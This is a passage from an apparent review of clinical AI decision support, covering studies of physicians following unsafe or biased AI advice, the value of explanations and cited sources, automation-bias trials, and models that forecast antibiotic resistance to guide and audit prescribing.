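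Unsafe advice also changed physicians' doses, although they mostly refused it. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The larger change is more than half the dose the AI Clinician recommended for the bypass patient. One likely reason for the difference is that the unsafe doses were further from normal practice.

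In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. This rarely worked, but two junior doctors who had meant to stop the advice agreed to let it through.

To find out whether the explanations had helped, the researchers had the physicians wear eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. This pattern suggests that they recognised a bad dose from their own knowledge.

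Physicians' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to where they looked. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but the similar training cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at the training cases about six times as much as chance would predict for an area of that size, a higher ratio than for any other explanation. The training cases contained more text, so they may have taken longer to read. For none of the four explanations did Nagendran and colleagues find a correlation across physicians between how useful they rated it and how much they looked at it.

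This study is weak evidence that explanations don't work. An explanation drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference of about a quarter, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. All four explanations appeared together, so their individual effects can't be separated. Every physician received explanations, so there was no comparison group without them.

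The biggest problem is that each patient scenario used the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, but it meant the explanations could not help physicians tell a dangerous dose from a sensible one, so physicians lost little by ignoring them. The experiment can show whether worried physicians turn to explanations, but not whether an explanation that revealed unsafe advice would have helped them.

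The 83% also needs cautious interpretation because the researchers deliberately chose extreme doses, and doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The researchers also told participants that the system had never been tested prospectively, which may have put them on guard.

Clinicians do much worse when the error is plausible and they have reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

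### Explanations that pointed to the flaw

A better test of explanations is to show clinicians a model with a known defect and an explanation that exposes it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to also see heat maps explaining the predictions.

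University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, but highlighted little of the lungs. A clinician who knew how to read the map had good reason to discard the prediction.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
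|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but this gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have restored all the lost accuracy. Jabbour attributes the limited benefit to clinicians having to understand both what a heat map is and what the particular one means.

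Heat maps add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following wrong recommendations.

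An explanation can even make bad advice harder to catch if people treat its presence as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor.

### Language models that give reasons

Heat maps and rankings take some training to read. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can give its reasons in ordinary prose, which any doctor can follow and compare with what they know. But the model generates those reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, and they may not reflect what determined the answer.

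In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with output from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. The output was either a brief answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a brief answer.

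The researchers suggest that written reasoning helps physicians notice when the model is wrong. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this.

| Model's output | Brief answer | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
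| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Ranked lists look harmful, perhaps because five named options seem to cover every possibility. But radiologists who read step-by-step reasons for a wrong diagnosis followed it as often as those who saw only a brief answer. They also accepted right diagnoses at least as readily when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, so there is little sign that they based their decisions on checking the reasoning.

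Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it answered briefly. The group had no significant advantage in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the format could matter most, and a different analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured step-by-step reasons. The figures for wrong advice come from only five cases for the brief answer, seven for the ranked list and four for step-by-step reasons.

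Fluent prose probably makes people trust wrong advice more, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it found tested this directly.

### Checking the sources

Many language-model tools now link to guidelines or papers, so a doctor can check a claim without trusting the model's reasoning. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's purpose. A trial in young adults might pass the first two checks and still be a poor guide to treating an 85-year-old.

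Invented sources have become rarer in some systems. *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) tested nine models on surgical information and found no invented references in five of them, but 34% of the references from Grok 3, an older model, were invented. Small errors are more common. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), 49.34% of citations in answers about orthopaedics fully matched the bibliographic record. That study counted typos as errors and did not check whether the cited papers supported the recommendations.

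For evidence to help, people also have to look at it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 members of the public judged an AI system's fact-checks with the evidence available on the same page. They rated that evidence as the most useful information they had, whether or not the system was right. Putting the relevant passage next to the advice may therefore help more than a link, although it is easier to consult evidence in a fact-checking task than with a patient waiting.

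In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw the answer and citations from a system called CORA, had to rate whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

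CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Checking sources helped physicians accept good advice. When they had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 17 of 50 if they didn't.

The same habit misled physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive or unsupportive sources, so physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously. A busy doctor is also unlikely to check sources as carefully as people whose task was to rate them.

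### Trials with deliberately wrong answers

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them worked through six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to error-free advice or to advice with serious errors inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, and the group offered flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

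*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

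The warning light alerts the doctor when other models disagree with the advice but gives no reasons, so it is closer to a second opinion than to an explanation. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. The light may work less well in practice, because other models can probably catch errors that researchers insert into one model's advice more easily than mistakes they all tend to make.

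Natural errors are harder to study because doctors might have made the same mistake unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by generating the AI's suggestions in every consultation but showing them only in some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor saw the suggestion and brief reasons for it, and in 38.8% where the suggestion was hidden. The difference could be due to chance, but without the hidden-suggestion consultations for comparison, all of the 55.8% might have looked like over-reliance.

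### Whether responsible use requires explanation

If explanations often fail to stop doctors from following bad advice, hospitals might do better to demand proof that a model works. Philosophers and doctors have argued about this for years. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither consensus nor movement towards one. Of the two leading figures they identify, Floridi would add explicability to the traditional principles of medical ethics, while London values accuracy above explicability.

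London argues that doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and that theories about mechanisms have proved less reliable than careful testing. Others add that doctors prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants without fully understanding how these drugs work. On this view, if a black box has performed better in proper tests, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will harm patients.

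Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over from a trial to other hospitals much better than a model's accuracy does. They cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that information about how developers built and tested a model can reveal such weaknesses, and that explaining individual outputs does not necessarily prevent them. They are probably right about the Thai hospital, where staff needed to know what kind of image the model required.

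If validation shows that a model is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor has reason to follow it whenever they disagree, though it will sometimes be wrong. The best argument for explanations is that a good one might help the doctor find some of those cases. Those who share London's view can fairly reply that this benefit has to be demonstrated, since explanations can also lead doctors to abandon correct decisions. Jabbour and colleagues' result gives little reason to assume the benefit.

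Explanations can also reveal a bad rule before anyone acts on it. One model learned that asthma protected patients with pneumonia, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients to intensive care and more of them survived. London argues that with fuller information about treatment, even a simple model would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. But somebody first has to notice that the information is missing. Inspecting the model's reasons is one way to notice, and an auditor with several weeks is better placed to do that than a doctor with two minutes.

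Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with validation. They argue that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true but of limited use to a hospital, which must choose among existing models trained on imperfect data. Rudin denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate in practice.

They also argue that an explanation is never strictly necessary, because a doctor who has other knowledge can combine it with the black box's output, and a doctor who has none couldn't judge the explanation anyway. Most doctors are somewhere in between. For example, a doctor who doesn't know the best vasopressor dose may still know that asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia.

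London's argument for relying on validation also requires that the validation exists. Little exists for sepsis dosing, so the argument gives a hospital no reason yet to trust the AI Clinician's doses. Antibiotic models are easier to validate because a laboratory can test their predictions.

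## Predicting drug resistance to guide and check antibiotic choices

An antibiotic model can predict existing resistance, where the infecting bacterium can already survive the drug, or emergent resistance, where a resistant infection follows treatment. A drug can have a low risk of one and a high risk of the other. For example, ciprofloxacin may kill the bacterium in a patient's urine, but a ciprofloxacin-resistant infection may follow within a month.

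Auditors can use a single culture to check predictions of existing resistance to several drugs. Predictions of emergent resistance are harder to audit because that resistance appears only in a later culture and only for the drug the patient took.

### Where emergent resistance comes from

In *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022) studied emergent resistance using the records of Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel. They identified 140,349 urinary tract infections between 2007 and 2019 that were treated with one of eight common antibiotics. They checked each one for an early recurrence, meaning another positive urine sample 4 to 28 days after the original.

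Even when the bacterium was susceptible to the prescribed antibiotic, 9.2% of infections recurred early. Across all treated infections, over 30% of early recurrences had gained resistance to the drug the patient had just taken, rising to 59% after ciprofloxacin. Roughly 3 in 100 treated infections came back with new resistance. Compared with no treatment, an antibiotic that the bacterium was susceptible to lowered the risk of recurrence but raised the risk of a resistant recurrence.

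Resistance can emerge when the original bacterium mutates, when it picks up a resistance gene, or when a different, already resistant strain replaces it. Chance mutations are almost impossible to predict for an individual patient. A resistant strain already living in the patient's gut is more predictable, because it may have caused an earlier infection that was recorded in a laboratory result.

To find out which was happening, the researchers collected 1,113 bacterial samples from 510 patients with early recurrences. They sequenced the *E. coli*, the species behind most urinary infections, and compared the bacteria from before and after treatment. The later bacterium was a different strain in 93% of cases where the infection had gained resistance, but in only 19% of cases where resistance hadn't changed.

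The result was clearest for ciprofloxacin. All 31 patients whose infections gained resistance to it had a new strain, even though *E. coli* readily mutates to resist this drug in the laboratory. For trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, nine of 12 had a new strain, and in the other three the bacterium had acquired a resistance gene. The researchers found no case in which the original strain had become resistant through a point mutation.

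The likely explanation is that the antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves an opening for resistant ones the patient already carries. Stracy and colleagues did not sample patients' gut bacteria, so they could only infer that the resistant ones were already there, but the medical records fit this explanation well. Patients whose earlier infections had resisted a drug were much more likely to develop emergent resistance after taking it, even when those infections were up to four years old. Past resistance was also a far better predictor than past antibiotic purchases.

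### Picking the drug with the lowest forecast risk

The researchers used these records to build a separate logistic regression model for each antibiotic. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs were the patient's age, sex, pregnancy, catheter use and earlier infections, including how many had been sensitive and how many resistant. The researchers fitted the models to data from earlier years and tested them on a later 14-month period.

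To recommend a treatment, the program takes the drugs that laboratory tests have shown to work against the patient's bacterium, forecasts the risk of emergent resistance for each, and picks the drug with the lowest risk. Models this simple are hardly black boxes, because a doctor could read their weights, but their forecasts can help check black-box systems.

The models' accuracy varied widely between drugs. Researchers often measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed resistance than to one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUC for urinary infections ranged from 0.62 for amoxicillin-clavulanate to 0.89 for nitrofurantoin, so a doctor should give much less weight to the amoxicillin-clavulanate forecast.

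Because this program compares forecasts from different models, an auditor needs to check each drug's calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) as well as its AUC. Suppose one model forecasts a 2% risk for drug A and another forecasts 3% for drug B. If drug B's forecast is accurate but drug A's model halves every true risk, the real risk for drug A is 4% and the program has picked the wrong drug. This error would not change the AUC of drug A's model, because halving every forecast leaves the order of patients the same.

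In one test, the researchers used only patients' actual outcomes. For each drug, they labelled the 15% of treatments with the highest predicted risk as "unrecommended". For every antibiotic tested, patients who had received an unrecommended drug developed resistance to it significantly more often than those who had received a recommended one.

The researchers then estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed the program. In 77% of the urinary infections, another matched antibiotic had a lower forecast risk than the one the doctor prescribed. Giving every patient the lowest-risk drug would have cut emergent resistance by an estimated 70%, from 3 in 100 infections to about 1 in 100.

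Such a policy could greatly increase the use of a few drugs, whatever their cost, side effects or convenience. The researchers therefore tried a version that kept each drug's total use the same and only changed which patients received it. The estimated reduction was 48%, which would leave about 1.5 in 100. In 7,365 wound infections, the estimated reductions were 74% with the original policy and 48% with the version that kept drug totals the same.

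A much simpler rule also reduced the risk, though by less than either version of the program. It picked an antibiotic at random but avoided any that the patient's earlier infections had resisted. So a hospital could get part of the benefit just by having doctors look up old culture results.

### Why the reductions are only estimates

No doctor in this study used the program's advice to treat a patient. For drugs a patient didn't take, the estimates depend on forecasts learned from other patients, whose infections may have been milder or more severe in ways the records don't show.

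The lowest of several uncertain resistance forecasts tends to be too optimistic, as does the highest of the AI Clinician's 25 Q-values. This may have inflated the 70% estimate, by an amount that depends on how precise the forecasts were.

Another obstacle is that the program chooses among drugs that match the infection, but a doctor making an empiric choice doesn't yet have the culture result that shows which drugs those are. That doctor would also need a forecast of existing resistance, because a drug with a 1% risk of emergent resistance is a poor choice if there is a 40% chance that it won't work.

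Only a trial could show how much resistance the program would prevent. The evidence from past records is a good reason to run one, because the sequencing provides a plausible mechanism and the models worked on data from after their training period.

### Weighing the chance of success against other aims

Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, designed an algorithm for choosing an antibiotic before the culture result is available. It predicts existing resistance but not emergent resistance. It accounts for future resistance indirectly, by favouring drugs in the World Health Organization's "Access" category, which are mostly narrow-spectrum antibiotics that may be less likely to promote resistance.

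The algorithm combines 15 prediction models, all trained on records from a Boston hospital. Thirteen estimate the probability that the bacterium is susceptible to a particular antibiotic. Another predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, and the last predicts toxic effects such as kidney or liver damage.

Doctors can't decide from probabilities alone whether a slightly better chance of success is worth a drip and a higher risk of side effects. To measure how they make this trade-off, the researchers asked 49 UK prescribers to rank 13 fictional antibiotics for treating a urinary infection, knowing only the drugs' properties. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each property had influenced the rankings. Prescribers most favoured drugs specific to urinary infections and most disliked toxic ones.

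The algorithm puts these pieces together in one formula:

value = P(susceptible) × (outcomes + properties + intravenous form × e^severity)

"Outcomes" covers the predicted risks of *C. difficile* and toxicity, and "properties" covers features such as Access status and whether the drug has an oral form. The prescribers' weights determine how much each counts. Severity runs from 0 for the least ill patients to 3 for the most ill. Since e³ is about 20, having an intravenous form counts about 20 times as much for the most ill patients as for the least ill.

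Here is an invented example with two drugs, one available only by mouth and one only by drip.

| | Oral drug | Intravenous drug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it works against the bacterium | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Weighted outcomes and properties | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Added for intravenous form, least ill patient | 0 | 0.3 |
| Added for intravenous form, sickest patient | 0 | 6.0 |
| **Value for the least ill patient** | 0.80 × 6.0 = **4.8** | 0.95 × 4.0 = **3.8** |
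| **Value for the sickest patient** | 0.80 × 6.0 = **4.8** | 0.95 × 9.7 = **9.2** |

The algorithm would recommend the oral drug for the least ill patient and the intravenous drug for the sickest. A doctor who disagrees can work out whether the dispute is about the probability or the weights. More data could settle only a dispute about the probability. For the least ill patient, the oral drug ranks higher as long as its chance of working is above about 63%. If the doctor knows that the patient's last two infections resisted it and puts the chance at 50%, its value falls to 3.0 and the intravenous drug ranks higher. A doctor who accepts the 80% estimate but values the oral drug's properties at 4.5 instead of 6.0 would also prefer the intravenous drug.

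An auditor can find a possible fault in the formula without patient records. If a group of prescribers gave intravenous drugs a negative weight, the formula would give drugs without an intravenous form a bonus that grew with severity, and so would favour tablets for the sickest patients. The pooled weights from the 49 prescribers don't cause this problem, but a hospital that substituted its own weights would need to check for it.

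### The simulation on emergency patients

Howard and colleagues compared the algorithm's choices with doctors' choices for 336 emergency department patients whose urine cultures had grown a bacterium. The records showed which drugs would have worked.

| Chosen drug | Algorithm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Worked against the bacterium | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Worked and was in the Access category | 75.6% | 11.9% |
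| Worked and had an oral form | 69.0% | 22.6% |
| Worked and had an intravenous form | 31.2% | 65.8% |

The small difference in the first row could be due to chance. The others are large, but the algorithm's weights favor Access drugs and oral forms, so it was bound to choose more of them. The useful finding is that it did so without an apparent loss in how often the drug worked.

The comparison may be unfair to the doctors. The algorithm assumes that someone has already decided to treat a urinary infection, but a third of these patients had no recorded symptoms suggesting one, and nearly half had no coded diagnosis. Some doctors may have chosen a broad drug because they suspected an infection elsewhere. The main findings still held in a subgroup of 112 patients who had a coded urinary infection and known allergy status.

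The algorithm also didn't distinguish bladder infections from kidney infections. It mostly chose nitrofurantoin for the least ill patients, and the researchers suggest removing that drug from the options when a doctor suspects the infection has spread to the kidneys. Because the simulation judged antibiotic choices only by laboratory susceptibility, it can't show whether patients would have recovered.

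Another difficulty is that the probabilities come from records of American patients between 2008 and 2019, while the weights come from prescribers working in the UK in 2024. Resistance in Boston may be a poor guide to resistance in Liverpool, and British priorities may not suit an American emergency department. Priorities varied even among the UK prescribers. When the weights came only from intensive care doctors, or only from surgeons, gentamicin had the highest typical value instead of nitrofurantoin. Only five general practitioners took part, although most antibiotic prescribing happens in primary care. The researchers intend each health system to repeat the ranking exercise with its own staff, which would correct the weights but not the probabilities.

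Some of the prediction models were also weak or unstable. The AUC for ampicillin susceptibility was 0.61. The *C. difficile* model had the best overall AUC, at 0.88, but its performance varied widely with the years used, from 0.89 when trained on 2008–2010 and tested on 2017–2019 to 0.61 when trained on 2017–2019 and tested on 2014–2016. The age of the training data can't explain this drop on its own, because the oldest data gave the best result. Having few cases may be part of the reason, since only 474 of about 87,000 patients had the infection. A hospital that saw only the overall AUC would have too much confidence in the model.

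### Four hospital trials of a resistance prompt

The four INSPIRE trials used working hospitals to test predictions of existing resistance. Each was cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers assigned whole hospitals, not individual patients, to the new system or to routine practice. This keeps doctors from applying habits learned from the system to patients in the comparison group.

*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial in urinary infections, which covered 127,403 adults in 59 US hospitals. The trials aimed to reduce the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics, which doctors often order because they fear a resistant bacterium. When a doctor ordered one of these drugs outside intensive care in the first three days of a hospital stay, software estimated the patient's risk of an infection that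 would need it. A prompt appeared only if the risk was below 10%. It recommended a standard drug, which the doctor could order with one click.

The estimate depended on which drug was ordered. An order for cefepime triggered a risk estimate for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that many standard drugs don't kill. An order for a carbapenem triggered that estimate and another for bacteria that make enzymes that disable many common antibiotics. The researchers had developed the risk models with data from 304,584 earlier patients, using more than 50 variables such as past resistant infections, recent antibiotics and how common resistance was at each hospital.

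CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* gives the results of all four trials, including a later analysis of the rest of the hospital stay.

| Infection | Hospitals | Cut in extended-spectrum use, days 1–3 | Cut after day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract | 59 | 17% | 11% |
| Pneumonia | 59 | 28% | 22% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 28% | 23% |
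| Abdominal | 92 | 35% | 23% |

The cuts may have been larger for skin and abdominal infections because overuse was more common to begin with. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *UH3 Project* reports that more than half of patients with these infections receive extended-spectrum drugs, though fewer than 5% have a resistant bacterium. In the urinary trial, about 40% of patients received these drugs before the prompts began.

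The researchers found no sign that patients came to harm. In the urinary trial, 3.7% of patients in the prompt hospitals later moved to intensive care, compared with 4.0% in the others. The confidence interval ran from a 15% lower rate to a 12% higher one, so the trial can't exclude a small increase. About 10% of patients in each group switched from a standard drug to a broader one, and the average stay did not differ significantly (6.5 days with prompts and 6.3 without). The main analysis left out patients who went to intensive care within the first two days, but the results barely changed when the researchers included those who moved on the second day.

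The other trials had similar safety results. Patient Safety Learning's *Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* (2024) reports no increase in intensive care transfers or length of stay. ContagionLive's *INSPIRE Trials Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing* reports no significant difference in either measure for abdominal infections. For skin infections, *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) reports average stays of 6.4 days with prompts and 6.5 days without them.

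### What changed doctors' choices

Doctors in the prompt hospitals also got extra education about resistance, and local teams received reports on individual doctors' prescribing, so the trials can't isolate the prompt's effect. Gohil and colleagues think the prompt mattered most, because the education and feedback were about the prompt and usually take longer to change behaviour.

In the urinary trial, doctors who saw the prompt switched to a standard drug in only 267 of 2,592 cases (10.3%). The larger change was in the drugs they chose before seeing it. Doctors initially chose an extended-spectrum drug for 13.3% of patients in the prompt hospitals, compared with 18.8% in the others. That gap amounts to about 1,500 patients, though the prompt hospitals had already used these drugs somewhat less before the trial. Doctors may have learned from previous prompts which patients were low-risk,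 or responded to the education and feedback. A hospital that installed only the prompt might therefore see a smaller effect.

The trial also doesn't show how much the individual forecasts contributed, because it compared the prompts with routine practice, not with a general reminder shown for every patient. About 8% of patients with cultures grew bacteria with the resistance enzymes and about 3% grew *Pseudomonas*, so the average patient was already below the 10% threshold for each. The software classed more than 94% of patients as low-risk, so a general reminder would have reached nearly the same people. But it would have given the wrong advice for the few high-risk patients, and doctors might have trusted it less.

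The forecasts passed a basic check, because fewer than 6% of the patients the software classed as low-risk later grew a resistant bacterium. The researchers also confirmed that the prompt appeared when it should. But the urinary trial did not measure emergent resistance, so it is still unknown whether using fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics led to fewer resistant infections later.

### Overriding an algorithm that anyone can read

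Doctors may override advice even when they can see exactly where it comes from. INHALE, a randomised trial in English intensive care units, studied a rapid test for patients with suspected pneumonia. The test detects bacteria and resistance genes directly in lung fluid, with no need to wait for a culture. Doctors could also use an algorithm, which the researchers published, that suggested an antibiotic after a positive result and favoured narrow-spectrum drugs where possible.

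In *Machine says go, doctor says no*, Stewart, Enne and colleagues (2026) examined 159 prescribing decisions from the trial. When the test found a bacterium, doctors prescribed a drug active against it in 98 of 111 cases (88%), but they prescribed what the algorithm suggested in only 36 (32%). In at least 62 cases, they chose an active drug other than the one suggested. When the test found nothing, they withheld antibiotics in only 6 of 48 cases (13%).

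Some of these overrides were probably right. A negative test doesn't rule out a bacterium it can't detect or an infection elsewhere in the body, and doctors who suspected another source of infection were less likely to act on the result. The researchers did not study why doctors overrode the algorithm, so nobody can tell which overrides were right.

The doctors also overestimated how often they followed the algorithm, reporting 60% of cases, nearly twice the true figure. To find out whether staff follow a system, auditors should therefore compare its advice with the actual prescriptions rather than ask the staff.

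Both INHALE and the urinary INSPIRE trial suggest that doctors are slow to act on reassuring results from a machine. Acting on a negative test or a low resistance forecast means giving less treatment, which may harm the patient if the result is wrong, while the benefit of less resistance is spread across other patients and over time. Clinicians in Bolton and colleagues' study of switching to oral antibiotics were similarly cautious.

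### Using a forecast to question a recommendation

Clinicians can use a resistance forecast to check a system that doesn't predict resistance. For example, a black-box system might recommend ciprofloxacin for a woman whose urine culture has grown *E. coli* sensitive to both ciprofloxacin and nitrofurantoin. A separate model, built as Stracy and colleagues describe, forecasts a 6% risk of emergent resistance with ciprofloxacin and 1% with nitrofurantoin. In her old results, the doctor finds two ciprofloxacin-resistant infections from the past three years, which probably explain the difference.

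The doctor still doesn't know why the system chose ciprofloxacin, but can now ask whether anything about this patient justifies an extra five percentage points of risk. A suspected kidney infection might justify it, because nitrofurantoin treats kidney infections poorly. If the patient has a simple bladder infection, the doctor has a good reason to reject the recommendation.

The size of the difference also matters. If it is five percentage points, doctors would have to change the drug for about 20 such patients to prevent one resistant infection. If it is half a point, they would have to change it for about 200, and an allergy, a side effect or the patient's preference could easily outweigh the benefit.

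Unlike most explanations, a separate forecast can serve as a second opinion. But the forecast and the recommendation may miss the same information if both draw on the same records. The INSPIRE software, for example, used only information from its own hospital company, so it could underestimate the risk for a patient who had a resistant infection treated elsewhere. A doctor can often learn about such an infection by asking the patient.

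### Adding up forecasts in an audit

An auditor can apply the same comparison to every recommendation a system made in a year. For each patient, the auditor forecasts the risk of emergent resistance for the drug the system recommended, the drug the doctor prescribed and the lowest-risk drug that matched the infection. The averages for 1,000 patients might look like this invented example.

| | Average forecast risk | Expected resistant infections per 1,000 patients |
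|---|---|---|
| System's recommendation | 3.0% | 30 |
| Doctor's prescription | 2.4% | 24 |
| Lowest-risk matched drug | 1.0% | 10 |

On these figures, following the system every time would lead to six more resistant infections than the doctors' own choices. The auditor would next look for the source of the extra risk. Suppose the system recommended ciprofloxacin for 250 of the 1,000 patients, and those recommendations account for 20 of the 30 expected infections. The average risk is 8% for the ciprofloxacin recommendations and 1.3% for the rest. The auditor would start with the ciprofloxacin group, and might find that the system does not use old culture results.

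The auditor has to test the forecasts against what happened before blaming the system. Among patients who took ciprofloxacin and had a forecast risk of around 8%, about 8% should have developed resistance. If only 4% did, the forecasts overstate the risk. Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be poor for some patients, so the auditor should also repeat the test for different groups. In Howard and colleagues' study, the model for meropenem susceptibility had an AUC of 0.73 for women and 0.61 for men.

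The hospital learns nothing from the audit if the developers trained the system to minimise the same forecast that the audit uses. The system would then always recommend the drug with the lowest forecast risk, even if the forecast was wrong. The auditor needs a forecast that someone else built, preferably from other data.

Adding up individual risks also leaves out the effect on other people. If a system moves thousands of patients to one antibiotic, resistance to that drug may spread through the community, but the forecasts will stay the same until someone updates the models. An auditor should therefore track the total use of each drug alongside the forecasts. Stracy and colleagues' 48% estimate also deserves more weight than their 70% estimate because the 48% estimate holds each drug's total use constant.

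### When resistance closes off later drugs

A urinary infection usually needs only a short course of treatment, but people with HIV take combinations of drugs for life. Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues explain in *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection* (2017) that drug-resistant virus remains stored in the body and can make the same or similar drugs useless later. A combination that works well now may therefore leave the patient with fewer options years later.

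The researchers compared two ways of choosing treatment, using the records of 32,960 patients and the 312 most common drug combinations. One model selected combinations likely to bring the virus below a set level soon after treatment began. The other compared patients' histories in the same way but selected combinations for the best long-term results. The researchers scored both models on 3,000 other patients over five years, adding points for a low level of virus and a healthy immune system and deducting points for resistance mutations. The short-term model scored about 2.2, and the long-term model scored between 5.4 and 9.5, depending on the estimation method. These scores are also estimates from past records, not trial results.

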